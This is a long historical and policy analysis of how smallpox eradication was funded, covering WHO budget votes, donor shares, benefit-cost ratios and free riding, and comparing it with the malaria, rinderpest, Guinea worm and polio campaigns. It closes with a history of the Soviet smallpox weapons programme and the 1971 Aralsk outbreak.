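Candau asked for the US$2,415,000 for smallpox separately from the regular budget, which let delegates show whether they would pay for the resolutions they had passed. The two sums together would bring WHO's 1967 budget to US$51.5 million, 15.8% more than in 1966.

WHO had calculated each country's share of the smallpox funding. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* compares these shares with what three governments estimated they were already spending on routine vaccination. The United States would pay US$801,660 a year and was spending an estimated US$20 million. Czechoslovakia would pay US$25,440 and was spending US$1 million. Britain would pay US$165,210 and was spending US$650,000. Imported outbreaks had also cost Britain US$3.8 million in 1962–63. WHO's Executive Board saw these figures in January, yet most members thought US$1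 million was enough for the first year.

The main objection was to the growth of WHO's budget. The French delegate, E. J. Aujaleu, argued that it should rise no faster than the national income of the countries that paid most of it, which meant 5% or 6%. He proposed a lower total with about US$1 million for smallpox, the smallest allocation proposed. Canada, Italy, Turkey and the Soviet Union supported him, although the Soviet Union had proposed eradication and had complained for years that WHO neglected it.

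The United States proposed US$1.4 million, with support from countries including Australia, Japan, West Germany, the Netherlands and Pakistan, which had smallpox. Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland were the only industrialized countries outside the Soviet bloc to speak for Candau's figure, alongside 19 developing countries.

| Proposal | Total budget (US$ million) | For smallpox (US$ million) | Votes for | Votes against | Votes needed |
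|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 50.0 | about 1.0 | 18 | 66 | 56 |
| United States | 50.4 | 1.4 | 36 | 54 | 60 |
| Director-General | 51.5 | 2.4 | 60 | 26 | 58 |

No WHO budget had ever passed by a smaller margin. If three of the 60 had voted the other way, it would have failed. The American delegation was resisting about US$1 million of extra smallpox money, a third of which its own government would have paid. Its resistance is much easier to explain as a policy of holding down the budgets of United Nations agencies than as a judgement about smallpox.

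The 26 states that voted against the budget still had to pay their shares of it. Five countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany, Britain and France) paid about 65% of the 1967 total, while 52 countries paid the minimum of US$21,320 each. A majority made up largely of poor countries had in effect taxed the rich ones. This was the closest the campaign's funding came to what a world government might do, although a state that refused to pay risked losing only its vote and WHO's services.

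### Who paid

The WHO history gives the following totals for 1967 to 1979.

| Source | US$ million | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|
| WHO regular budget | 33.6 | 11% |
| WHO special account for smallpox (voluntary gifts) | 37.6 | 13% |
| Bilateral aid, from one government to another | 24.3 | 8% |
| Other United Nations bodies | 2.5 | 1% |
| International total | 98.0 | 33% |
| Endemic countries | about 200 | 67% |

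The figure for the endemic countries is by far the least certain, because it relies on financial data from Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia and on patchier records from the others. The international figures are more reliable but not exact, because donors set their own values for gifts in kind and nobody tried to value the help of local groups such as the Red Cross and the Boy Scouts.

In 1966 WHO forecast that the campaign would need US$48.5 million from abroad over ten years. The final figure was twice that, but it covers 13 years and a period of high inflation. In the ten years of the forecast, international spending was US$77 million. Adjusted by the price index implied in WHO's own smallpox accounts, that is about US$63 million in 1967 prices, or 30% over the forecast. This was reasonably close, given that the planners had just multiplied the expected number of vaccinations by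 ten cents and assigned 30% of the result to foreign donors. As they expected, two-thirds of the international money came from outside WHO's regular budget.

A few countries gave most of the US$67 million contributed outside WHO's regular budget. The United States gave 25.0 million, Sweden 15.7 million, the Soviet Union 8.8 million, the Netherlands 2.8 million and Canada 2.5 million. Including its share of the regular budget, the United States provided over a third of all the international money.

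The next largest donor after Canada was a private body, the Japan Shipbuilding Industry Foundation, with US$1.8 million. Britain and Denmark gave about US$1 million each. Iran gave US$874,000, more than the governments of Japan or West Germany. Tata's steel company in India gave US$536,000, also more than West Germany. The list in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* does not include France or Italy, so they may have paid nothing beyond their compulsory shares.

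The money also came late. Bilateral aid made up more than half of international spending until 1970, mostly as American support for western and central Africa and Soviet vaccine for Asia. It shrank once the African programme had succeeded and India was making more of its own vaccine. Total international spending fell from US$7.5 million in 1969 to US$5.0 million in 1973, the year greatly intensified campaigns began in the last five endemic countries. It then rose to US$13.3 million in 1975. More than 90% of the special account's spending came after 1973. Henderson, quoted by Barrett, put the donors' combined cash gifts in the first seven years at under US$200,000 a year.

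### The value of the Soviet vaccine

The US$8.8 million figure for the Soviet Union's contribution is almost certainly too low. Most donors valued their vaccine at US$10–16 per thousand doses, but producing it in an industrialized country in the early 1970s cost US$30–40. The Soviet Union gave more than 1,400 million doses directly to other countries between 1958 and 1979. At US$30–40 per thousand, those doses would be worth US$42–56 million, about twice the total American contribution.

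That comparison favors the Soviet Union, because the American figure starts in 1967 and many of the Soviet doses arrived earlier. A narrower estimate covers only 1967 to 1979, when donors gave 407 million doses through WHO and the Soviet Union supplied more than 60% of them, or at least 244 million. The accounts list this vaccine at US$3.5 million, but it would have cost US$7–10 million to produce.

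The accounts also include US$5.3 million for vaccine and other aid that the Soviet Union sent directly in the same years. If all of this was vaccine at the average donor's price of US$17 per thousand doses, it was about 310 million doses, which cost US$9–12 million to produce. On these assumptions, the Soviet contribution for 1967–79 was worth roughly US$17–22 million, equal to or more than Sweden's. Valuing other countries' vaccine at production cost would also raise their contributions, including that of the United States, which gave 190 million doses, but vaccine was a smaller part of what they provided.

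### What eradication was worth

*Lessons and Benefits* estimates that smallpox cost the world more than US$1.35 billion in 1967. Developing countries bore at least US$1 billion of this through deaths, treatment and vaccination. Industrialized countries bore about US$350 million, nearly all of it for keeping the disease out, which was more than the entire 13-year campaign cost.

The usual benefit-cost ratio assumes that smallpox would otherwise have gone on costing US$1.35 billion every year. At a discount rate of 3%, avoiding that cost forever is worth 1.35 ÷ 0.03, or US$45 billion. Dividing by the cost of the campaign gives two results:

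- US$45 billion ÷ US$298 million (all spending) ≈ 150 to 1
- US$45 billion ÷ US$98 million (international spending only) ≈ 450 to 1

In 2004 Barrett used the higher ratio, treating the international money as the extra cost of eradicating smallpox instead of controlling it. This assumes the endemic countries would have spent their US$200 million on smallpox anyway. That is plausible because developing countries were already spending about US$50 million a year on vaccination, and US$200 million over 13 years is only about US$15 million a year.

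He has also published other ratios. The abstract of his 2007 paper, *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, gives a ratio that "exceeded 400:1", which fits the same method. His 2003 paper gives about 90 to 1 without showing the working, but counting all spending and discounting at 5% produces almost exactly that number. For the United States alone, he compared a saving of US$150 million a year, worth US$5 billion at a 3% discount rate, with an international bill of about US$100 million, a ratio of 50 to 1.

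All these ratios are generous. The US$1 billion for developing countries is mostly the lost output of people who died, extrapolated from one study of India that valued each death at about US$825. Smallpox was also retreating before 1967, so it would probably have cost less in later decades even without eradication. The ratios are also calculated as if the benefit started immediately, but most countries had to keep vaccinating until the late 1970s.

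To test the effect of delay, suppose that nobody gained anything until 1980 and that the campaign's cost was spread evenly over the 13 years. The benefit-cost ratio for all spending then falls from 150 to about 125 at a 3% discount rate, and to about 24 at 10%. Eradication was an excellent investment on any of these assumptions, so errors in the estimate cannot explain why money was short.

Industrialized countries paid a third of the cost of eradication. Whether that was a fair share depends on what counts as a benefit. If avoided deaths count, at the value used for India, these countries received about a quarter of the gain, so their share of the cost looks roughly proportionate. If only the money saved on vaccination, treatment and quarantine counts, they received about five-sixths of the gain.

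### The shortages

The budget gaps were small beside these benefits. In November 1974 Halfdan Mahler, by then WHO's Director-General, appealed for US$3.3 million. By early January he had received US$2.1 million, and at least five more countries had suggested they might give. In July 1975 the smallpox staff estimated they would need about US$5 million beyond WHO's regular budget through 1977. They had less than half of it, mostly for 1975. For each of the next two years they could count on only US$345,000, less than a quarter of the amount required. The total shortfall was US$2.85 million, about what the United States was spending every week to protect itself from smallpox.

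Henderson had expected donors to come forward once the end was in sight. In February 1976 Ethiopia was the only country known to have smallpox, but he wrote to the WHO regional director responsible for Sudan and Somalia that he could not pay for the Ethiopian programme beyond April or May. Money for Bangladesh, which still had to search for hidden cases, would run out in March. The regional director wanted an epidemiologist for Sudan and Somalia in case the disease was spreading there unnoticed. Henderson agreed that one was needed but was very worried about paying for it. Smallpox was in Somalia by autumn, although nobody can say whether one more epidemiologist would have kept it out.

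WHO's regular budget was little help. Its spending on smallpox stayed near US$3 million a year from 1969 to 1975, while inflation cut the real value by almost a quarter. Most of the voluntary cash that arrived between 1974 and 1978 was earmarked for particular countries, so staff could not move it to other countries when outbreaks appeared there.

UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, had given heavily to malaria eradication, but its managers were disappointed with that campaign and had decided not to support another attempt to eradicate a disease. In 1965 its representative told the Assembly that it could not join a similar worldwide campaign against smallpox. UNICEF gave US$428,000 for vaccine and production equipment between 1967 and 1972, and nothing afterwards. The United Nations Development Programme gave only about US$300,000, partly because its procedures for approving projects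 were slow and complicated.

Sweden did most to fill the gap. When the intensified campaign in India proved far harder than WHO had expected, Sweden gave more than US$9 million for it between 1974 and 1976. Sweden, Norway and Denmark together gave more than US$5 million for Bangladesh. The United States also increased its funding. The US Public Health Service spent nearly US$2 million on helicopters for Ethiopia from 1974, and AID gave US$3 million for the Ethiopian programme in 1976–77, after Henderson's warning.

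### How far free riding explains it

Barrett thinks donors held back partly because they expected others to pay. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* accepts this explanation and discusses how much harder cooperation must be when states' interests are less aligned. Some of the evidence fits Barrett's explanation. France and Italy apparently relied on other countries' gifts, and the United States left gaps it could have closed at trivial cost.

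Sweden's role fits less well. If protection against smallpox cost Sweden 25 cents per person a year, as Fenner and colleagues assume for industrialized countries other than the United States, eradication saved its 8 million people about US$2 million a year. The United States saved 75 times as much but gave only 1.6 times as much. Sweden still came out ahead in the long run, but a government that wanted a country with more at stake to pay would have left the funding to the United States.

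The source of the Scandinavian money suggests another motive. Sweden, Norway and Denmark took it from aid they had already set aside for India and Bangladesh, and passed it through WHO for convenience. They were choosing how best to spend their aid in those countries, which they would have had reason to do even if ending smallpox had saved them nothing. This is some evidence against the theory that rich states pay because they expect a return.

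Donors' doubts that eradication would succeed probably explain more of the shortage before 1974 than free riding does. Donors had given WHO's malaria account almost US$18 million between 1956 and 1962, so they were willing to pay for eradication when they believed in it. Malaria eradication then failed. Gifts for smallpox rose from US$1.3 million in 1973 to US$10.5 million in 1975, as success became more likely. But doubt cannot explain why money was still hard to get in 1976. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, each contribution required a personal appeal by the smallpox staff, and often several.

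Governments also did not know how much they stood to gain. The American delegates of 1966 had an estimate that their country spent US$20 million a year on vaccination. The US$150 million figure comes from a later study of costs in 1968. Even the lower estimate would have justified paying the whole forecast bill of US$48.5 million if the campaign had more than about one chance in ten of success, allowing for a ten-year wait. The later study also supports Barrett's point that the savings were thinly spread. Of the US$150 million, US$42 million was working time lost to vaccination and its side effects, and US$14.5 million was for health checks on international traffic and delays to ships.

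More money would not always have ended smallpox sooner. In 1967 WHO's South-East Asia region, which included India, spent only US$295,000 of the US$815,000 allocated to it, because few national programmes were ready. India's vaccination campaign was held back by its method before it was held back by a lack of money. By February 1969, however, most countries had started programmes, and Henderson told a colleague that "the honeymoon is over with respect to finances". From then on, any delay that a few million dollars could have prevented was a bad bargain for the donors, who were spending about US$350 million a year to protect themselves against smallpox.

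## Was smallpox an easy case?

The smallpox campaign succeeded with little money, much of it late, and without any authority forcing a government to join. A sceptic could object that so little cooperation may have been enough because smallpox was the easiest human disease to eradicate. The people who ran the programme partly agreed, writing in *Lessons and Benefits* that it "cannot serve as a template" for other campaigns, and that nobody in 1988 could propose an eradication programme with prospects as good as theirs had been.

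### The sceptic's case

Smallpox lived only in people, so it could not return from wildlife once the last patient had recovered. Yellow fever, rabies and plague also infect animals, and Fenner and his colleagues saw no chance of eradicating them with the technology of the time. Nobody carried smallpox for years without showing it, whereas the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and leprosy can lie dormant in a person for decades. Survivors' lifelong immunity and a heat-stable vaccine also helped.

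These traits reduced the work governments had to do. Visible cases made surveillance and containment possible, and Ethiopia did both with fewer than 100 staff.

Yaws, a bacterial skin infection, is a good example of what happens when some cases are hard to detect. A single dose of penicillin cures it, and campaigns in the 1950s and 1960s reduced it very quickly. But it spread again from people with low-level infections that the campaigns had trouble finding. Ending it would have meant examining everyone in affected areas repeatedly, and governments and donors lost interest as cases became rare. Yaws later came back in many African countries. Its eradication is still off track, according to WHO's announcement of its latest report on tropical diseases (carried by allAfrica, 2026).

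Measles lives only in people, and one cheap dose protects 90–95% of those who receive it. But it spreads too fast for containment to work, and infants cannot be vaccinated until they lose their mothers' antibodies at 6 to 12 months. The United States had money, a vaccine and a target of stopping transmission by 1982, but did not succeed until 2000.

Smallpox's biology made eradication possible, but it does not explain when eradication happened. The virus was no different from 1959 to 1966, when governments had voted for eradication but did little about it. In the 1960s, many scientists believed that human diseases were too well adapted to be eradicated. Fenner and his colleagues recalled that the gap between success and failure was narrow in several countries, and that lucky political developments often decided the result.

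### Seven conditions

The history of the campaign suggests seven conditions that helped to bring every country in:

1. No state gained from the disease surviving.
2. The weakest countries lacked means more than will, so outside help could make the difference.
3. Rich states gained enough from eradication to pay for that help.
4. Rival powers each had a reason to sponsor the work.
5. Success could be seen and certified.
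6. A neutral body could coordinate the work and take the credit.
7. A cheap, proven tool existed.

All seven conditions held for smallpox, though some only loosely. Ethiopia's government lacked the will for nearly three years, and rich states paid reluctantly despite what they stood to gain. Two of the conditions, visible cases and an effective vaccine, came from the virus's biology. The other five concern interests and politics. If biology decides the outcome, campaigns against biologically difficult diseases should fail even with favourable politics, and campaigns against easy ones should succeed even without some of the political advantages.

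### Malaria

WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria began in 1955 and had much of the support that the smallpox staff later struggled to get. The United States and UNICEF contributed heavily, and between 1959 and 1966 WHO spent 54 times as much of its regular budget on malaria as on smallpox. In 1969 the World Health Assembly gave up on eradicating malaria worldwide in the near future.

The campaign's main tool was DDT, an insecticide that teams sprayed on the inside walls of houses to kill mosquitoes resting there after a bite. It was cheap and helped several countries eliminate malaria. But teams had to return to every house regularly for years, and in many places the mosquitoes became resistant. People who have had malaria many times can carry the parasite without feeling ill, so health workers could not find the remaining infections by looking for the sick. The campaign also left out most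 of tropical Africa, where transmission was most intense. Eradication requires stopping transmission even in the countries with the worst conditions, so the campaign could not have reached its stated goal even if everything else had gone well.

More money would have paid for more spraying, but neither money nor a second superpower sponsor could have made DDT work on resistant mosquitoes.

Governments also gain less from eliminating malaria than they did from eradicating smallpox. A country that eliminates malaria usually has to go on guarding against its return. Sicuri and colleagues describe a study that estimated, for eight countries, the chance that elimination would cost less than control over 50 years. The estimates ranged from 0% to 42%. Elimination may still be worthwhile for the lives it saves, but governments cannot count on recovering the cost.

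### Rinderpest

Rinderpest was a viral disease of cattle and buffalo that could kill most of a herd. In 1994 the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) started the Global Rinderpest Eradication Programme, which aimed to end transmission by 2010. The FAO declared the disease eradicated in 2011. Smallpox is the only other disease to have been eradicated.

The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so superpower rivalry cannot have motivated the 1994 programme, though it may have contributed to earlier stages. African governments had run joint cattle vaccination campaigns with foreign aid since the 1960s, and the programme built on their work. But governments completed the final stage, where Barrett's last-country problem should be worst, without competing sponsors.

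The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations*, published the day after the announcement, treats the rinderpest programme as support for Barrett's 2003 view that eradication may need strong international institutions. Rinderpest is weak evidence for that, because FAO could coordinate campaigns and give advice but had no more power than WHO to compel a government. Governments also had their own reason to finish, since a country free of rinderpest could export cattle more easily, whatever its neighbours did.

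Rinderpest was biologically similar to smallpox. One vaccination protected an animal for life, survivors were immune, and there were no long-term carriers. By the 1990s vets had a vaccine that could go for weeks without refrigeration. Wild buffalo could catch the disease, but the virus did not persist among them once it had disappeared from nearby cattle. Rinderpest, the second disease people eradicated, counts against the Cold War explanation, but it also supports the sceptic, because it shared most of the features that made smallpox easier to eradicate.

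### Guinea worm

People catch Guinea worm disease by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying the worm's larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister, usually on the leg or foot. Many sufferers put the limb in water to relieve the burning, and the worm then releases more larvae. There is no vaccine or medicine. Health workers teach people to filter their drinking water and stay out of ponds while a worm is emerging, and they treat infested water.

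The World Health Assembly resolved in 1986 to eliminate guinea worm disease, and the Carter Center, a charity founded by the former American president Jimmy Carter, took the lead that year. There were about 3.5 million cases a year in 21 countries at the time. According to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026), there were 15 human cases in 2024 and 10 in 2025, of which four each were in Chad and Ethiopia and two in South Sudan. The 2025 figure was provisional in January, but WHO repeated it in its report that November. WHO has certified 200 countries as free of the disease, and six remain uncertified.

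Rich countries had almost nothing to gain from eradicating Guinea worm. It never threatened them, and they had no vaccination programme to stop. In Barrett's terms, paying for such work is aid, not an investment. The affected countries get the economic benefit, mostly because people no longer miss farm work. Sicuri and colleagues cite an estimate that this benefit gave the campaign a return of 29% a year, assuming that each infection disables someone for five weeks. Donors still paid for almost 40 years, and for most of that time there was no superpower rivalry.

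Animals are now the main obstacle to eradicating Guinea worm. Dogs and other animals also catch the worm and can contaminate ponds just as people can. The Carter Center's 2025 figures add up to 683 infected animals, about 68 for every human case, including 445 in Cameroon, 147 in Chad and 70 in Angola. Chad cut infections in domestic animals by 47% in a year, but the worldwide total rose slightly. In November 2026, authorities in Moyen-Chari province in southern Chad toured communities to renew their efforts because animal infections were increasing there again, according to Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026).

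In 1988 Fenner and his colleagues expected the main problem in eradicating Guinea worm to be getting donors interested in a little-known disease of remote villages. They described the worm as a parasite of people and did not mention animals. Even experts can therefore misjudge whether a disease is easy to eradicate, and may discover the mistake only when the campaign is nearly over.

Their concern about donors was still reasonable. WHO's 2026 report on tropical diseases found that a few donors provided nearly 80% of international aid for these diseases between 2018 and 2024. Available resources are 30% below their level before the COVID-19 pandemic. These figures cover some 20 diseases, so funding for Guinea worm may be better or worse.

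### Polio and the problem of stopping vaccination together

Polio is a viral infection that mostly affects young children and can paralyse them permanently. In 1988 the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate it by 2000. WHO, UNICEF, the CDC and Rotary International, a network of service clubs, formed the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), and the Gates Foundation later joined them.

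Hustvedt's master's thesis, *Disease eradication and the challenges of global resource mobilization* (University of Bergen, 2014), compares the polio campaign's plan with its results. Annual cases fell from 350,000 in 1988 to 650 in 2011, but the campaign missed its target dates of 2000 and 2005 and was about to miss a third, in 2014. It was originally expected to cost US$1 billion, but donors and governments had spent US$9 billion by 2013. The Intensified Programme, by comparison, had ten years to end smallpox and took ten years and ten months.

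Polio has no animal host, but its vaccine is harder to use than the smallpox vaccine. The oral version is cheap and needs no needle, but health workers must keep it cold almost until they give it, and each child needs at least three doses. If each round of vaccination reached 90% of children and missed the rest at random, 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would receive all three doses, below the 83% threshold for polio. In practice, the same children in remote or dangerous districts often miss every round, which leaves groups in which the virus can keep spreading.

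Most polio infections go unnoticed. About one infected person in 200 becomes paralysed, so a chain of 200 infections has a 37% chance of paralysing nobody (0.995 to the power of 200), and a chain of 600 still has a 5% chance. By the time a doctor identifies a case, the virus may have spread too far beyond the patient's neighbours for the kind of containment that worked against smallpox. This also makes eradication harder to certify, so the Global Polio Eradication Initiative has to test sewage as well as look for paralysed children.

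The oral vaccine can also cause outbreaks. It contains live, weakened polioviruses, which a vaccinated child excretes for several weeks. These can infect other children, usually protecting them too. The spread soon stops where most children are immune, but where many are not, the virus keeps passing from child to child, and over a year or more it can mutate until it causes paralysis again. Epidemiologists call this circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus. GPEI (2025) has two goals, which are to eradicate type 1, the last of the three wild types, and to eliminate the vaccine-derived form of type 2.

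Unlike the oral polio vaccine, the smallpox vaccine contained a different virus from the one it protected against and could not turn into it, so each government could stop vaccinating once it was satisfied that smallpox had gone. If one country gives up the oral polio vaccine while its neighbour continues, children born there afterwards have no protection against vaccine virus that crosses the border. The end of polio vaccination is therefore another coordination game, in which each country can safely stop only if the others stop at about the same time.

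Governments have already tried withdrawing one type of poliovirus from the oral vaccine. After experts declared wild type 2 eradicated in 2015, more than 150 countries dropped type 2 from the vaccine within the same two weeks in the spring of 2016, although no authority could have forced them to. But some type 2 vaccine virus was still circulating, and children born after the change had little protection against spreading it. Outbreaks multiplied, and health workers had to fight them with more live type 2 vaccine, which sometimes started new outbreaks where too few children received it.

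The injected polio vaccine, made from killed virus, cannot cause such outbreaks, but it costs more and does less to stop the virus spreading. Many rich countries already use it and may continue after eradication as insurance. They would then lose much of the saving from ending vaccination, which made smallpox eradication such a good investment for them. In 2004 Barrett judged polio eradication worthwhile provided countries could stop vaccinating after certification.

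Sicuri and colleagues cite a study that put the net benefit of polio eradication at US$40–50 billion between 1988 and 2035, with 85% going to low-income countries. That leaves US$6–7.5 billion for all other countries combined. Barrett put the benefit of smallpox eradication to the United States alone at US$5 billion, from a campaign that cost donors about US$100 million.

### Polio at the end of 2026

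Wild polio is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which had 52 cases between them in 2025. Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October 2026, twice its total for all of 2025 (VOA, *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan*, 2026). Pakistan had 12 by 4 December, down from 31 in 2025 (Arab News, *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive*, 2026). The world therefore had at least 54 cases in 2026, slightly more than in 2025. If one infection in 200 causes paralysis, those cases represent about 11,000 infections.

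In September 2024 Afghanistan's Taliban government banned house-to-house vaccination, so parents now have to take their children to mosques and other fixed sites. VOA contrasts the recent polio totals with the two cases of 2022 and the six of 2023. The Afghan authorities blame the large number of refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). The ban and the returning refugees could both be responsible, because returning families can bring the virus but it spreads only where enough children lack protection. Pakistan's cases fell while Afghanistan's doubled, so arrivals from Pakistan are unlikely to explain the whole increase.

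In July 2026 Ziad Memish and Jamal Ahmed toured both countries with the board that oversees GPEI. They met a father in Kandahar who had travelled an hour to have his son vaccinated, and noted that many families could not make such a journey. In *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed* (2026), Memish and Ahmed called home visits the quickest and most effective way to reach every child.

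Pakistan's government supports polio vaccination and planned to reach more than 45 million children in December 2026. Ten of the country's 12 polio cases were in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province bordering Afghanistan. Four of those were in Bannu district, where insecurity keeps vaccination teams from reaching some children. Militants and some clerics have spread the false claim that the vaccine causes infertility. Armed groups also attack vaccination teams, and in November suspected militants killed two police officers who were guarding a team.

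These obstacles differ from Barrett's last-country problem, which a donor can solve with a large enough transfer. The Taliban allow vaccination but restrict how it happens, and Pakistan's militants are not a government. Money can pay for more vaccinators, but it may not persuade either group to let them in. Ethiopia's early refusal was similar, and WHO overcame it through persistence and some luck.

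Polio eradication is also short of money. According to GPEI (2025), its 2026 budget has been cut by 30%, and its strategy for 2022–29 still lacks US$1.7 billion. That gap is more than twice what foreign donors and international bodies spent on smallpox, adjusted for inflation. The News' *Polio eradication remains achievable despite 30% budget cut* attributes the shortfall mainly to a retreat from foreign aid led by the United States, which was also leaving WHO, with further cuts by Germany and Britain. In October 2026 the British Polio Fellowship, a charity, published a doctors' warning about the British government's decision to end direct funding for GPEI. Levin (2026), in *World Polio Day*, described the decision as a danger to Britain too, because vaccination rates there were falling and laboratories were finding the virus in sewage more often.

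The cuts affect Africa, where no wild virus is endemic but vaccine-derived outbreaks continue. WHO's regional director, Mohamed Janabi, warned that further vaccination rounds against type 2 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no funding (Ake 2026, *World Polio Day*). Elsewhere, the vaccine still worked well when teams could deliver it. Vaccinators reached 168 million children in 22 African countries between January and September, and independent assessors confirmed that type 2 outbreaks had ended in five countries.

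Free riding explains some of the funding gap, but perhaps less than theory suggests. Hustvedt asked students to decide how much to contribute to polio eradication over 20 years, either for the United States alone or for a group of five rich countries. If free riding were the main problem, those deciding for one country should have given much less. The difference was weak, and information about the benefits of eradication had no effect. Hustvedt acknowledges that students may not behave like finance ministers, but the result fits the evidence from smallpox that governments undervalued what they would gain.

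### Comparing the five campaigns

The ratings below are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Condition | Smallpox | Malaria, 1955–69 | Rinderpest | Guinea worm | Polio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state gained from the disease surviving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weakest countries lacked means more than will | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Not in Afghanistan |
| Rich states gained enough to pay | Yes | Little | Partly | No | Partly |
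| Rival powers each had a reason to sponsor the work | Yes | Mainly the United States | No | No | No |
| Success could be seen and certified | Yes | No | Yes | In people, less easily in animals | With difficulty |
| A neutral body could coordinate and take the credit | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| A cheap, proven tool existed | Yes | Until mosquitoes became resistant | Yes | Cheap, but it depends on people's habits | Cheap, but it can cause outbreaks |
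| Result | Eradicated, 1980 | Abandoned | Eradicated, 2011 | 10 human cases in 2025 | At least 54 wild cases in 2026 |

Superpower rivalry looks helpful but unnecessary for eradicating a disease, because governments eradicated rinderpest without it. It helped the smallpox campaign because sponsors were needed when the failure of malaria eradication was making donors wary.

A direct gain for rich states also looks unnecessary for getting close to eradication, since Guinea worm has come close without one. Such a gain may still help keep the money coming, because donors who give out of generosity can stop when their budgets or governments change, as some polio donors are doing. But smallpox donors were slow to pay even though they stood to gain a great deal, so self-interest is a weak guarantee of funding.

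A reliable tool and visible success are the conditions most likely to be necessary for eradication. The smallpox and rinderpest campaigns had both, while the malaria campaign lost its reliable tool and had no easy way to find hidden infections. The tool need not be a vaccine, since filters and health education have almost ended Guinea worm in people. But it must stop transmission even in the worst-served places.

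Eradication also seems to require willing authorities, because a disease can survive in a single territory that keeps vaccinators out and spread from there. But a government's attitude can change during a campaign, as Ethiopia's did, so not every government has to be willing at the start.

The five cases don't show whether a disease can be eradicated when a state gains from it, because no state gained in any of them. The importance of a neutral body is almost as hard to judge, because every campaign, including the one that failed, had an international organisation or charity to coordinate it.

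With only five cases, it is easier to show that a condition is unnecessary than that it is necessary. One success without superpower rivalry shows that eradication does not always need it, but two successes are far too few to show that any condition is always needed. Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so almost any theory could fit the five combinations here. The cases also influenced each other. Malaria's failure made smallpox harder to fund, and the end of smallpox encouraged governments to attempt polio. Anyone rating the conditions already knows how each campaign turned out, which makes it tempting to describe a successful tool as proven and a failed one as flawed.

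The sceptic's explanation also rests on too few cases. The two eradicated diseases, smallpox and rinderpest, had favourable biology, and polio and Guinea worm each lack some of those advantages, but two successes are too few to separate the effect of biology from that of everything else. Guinea worm would be the first disease whose eradication brought rich donors almost no benefit. A failure would be harder to interpret, because either infected dogs or donors having little to gain could explain it.

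## What cooperation did not secure

None of the five campaigns faced a government that wanted the disease to survive, but the smallpox campaign depended on one that wanted to keep the virus. While the Soviet Union was donating most of the campaign's vaccine, its army was secretly making smallpox into a weapon. The Soviet government signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but kept making them.

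### The Soviet smallpox weapon

The fullest account of the Soviet smallpox weapons program comes from Ken Alibek, an army doctor who became first deputy chief of Biopreparat in 1988 and moved to the United States in 1992. Biopreparat was officially a state pharmaceutical agency, but its main job was to develop biological weapons. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the Soviet Union opened its first smallpox weapons factory in 1947 near Zagorsk, outside Moscow, and in the 1970s the military command ordered a standing stockpile of 20 tons.

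The book also links the weapon to the campaign against the disease. In 1959 a traveller from India infected 46 people in Moscow, and partly for that reason the Soviet government sent a medical team to help fight smallpox in India, where Soviet vaccine was helping to end the epidemic. Alibek says that KGB agents went too and brought back a strain, isolated in 1967, that became the army's main smallpox weapon.

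Eradication made smallpox more useful as a weapon, because the number of unprotected people grew every year after governments stopped vaccinating. According to Alibek, Soviet planners put smallpox on the list of weapons to improve between 1981 and 1985 soon after the declaration of May 1980. The work was half-hearted at first. In December 1987 Alibek's superior told him to supervise plans for a new smallpox weapon, under a five-year plan that Mikhail Gorbachev had signed. Much of the work was to take place at Vector, a virus research institute in Siberia.

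Other evidence supports this outline. Serguei Popov, who had worked at Biopreparat facilities for more than 16 years, wrote in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) that Soviet scientists developed a smallpox weapon in the early 1970s and tested it on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea. A table by Zilinskas lists the Zagorsk institute, the island and Vector among the main Soviet sites for offensive work in the 1980s. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, says international inspectors visited some of the facilities when the Cold War ended and found laboratories for turning smallpox, plague and anthrax into weapons. It says the programme had 60,000 or more staff. Henderson, who had relied on Soviet officials for a decade, also accepted that the Soviet Union had worked on a smallpox weapon.

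Details such as the size of the stockpile and the KGB's part in obtaining the strain are less certain, because Alibek is the main source for them. He took charge of smallpox work only in 1987, so he must have learned the earlier history from colleagues and files. He also wrote the book to warn Americans that they were unprepared, which gave him a reason to stress the danger.

### The outbreak at Aralsk

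In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Three of them, all unvaccinated, died. The Soviet Union had long been free of endemic smallpox, and it kept the outbreak secret. Tucker and Zilinskas published a translation of the official Soviet report in 2002.

The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries researcher whose ship passed about 15 kilometres from Vozrozhdeniye at the end of July. The Soviet report concluded that she had caught smallpox in one of the ports where the ship called, but in 2002 she said she had never left the ship. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argued that a weapons test on the island had infected her. Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, had already told a Moscow newspaper that the outbreak was related to testing there. If they are right, as Tucker (2002) pointed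 out, Aralsk is the first evidence that the Soviet Union tested a smallpox weapon in the open air and that the testing killed civilians.

Jack Woodall, an infectious disease specialist in Brazil, was more cautious. The dates in the Soviet report conflict with each other, and smallpox was still endemic in Afghanistan, and workers from Aralsk handled Afghan cargo. *Sandia's Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain*, in Sandia National Laboratories' own newspaper, conceded that Zelicoff's evidence "isn't definitive".

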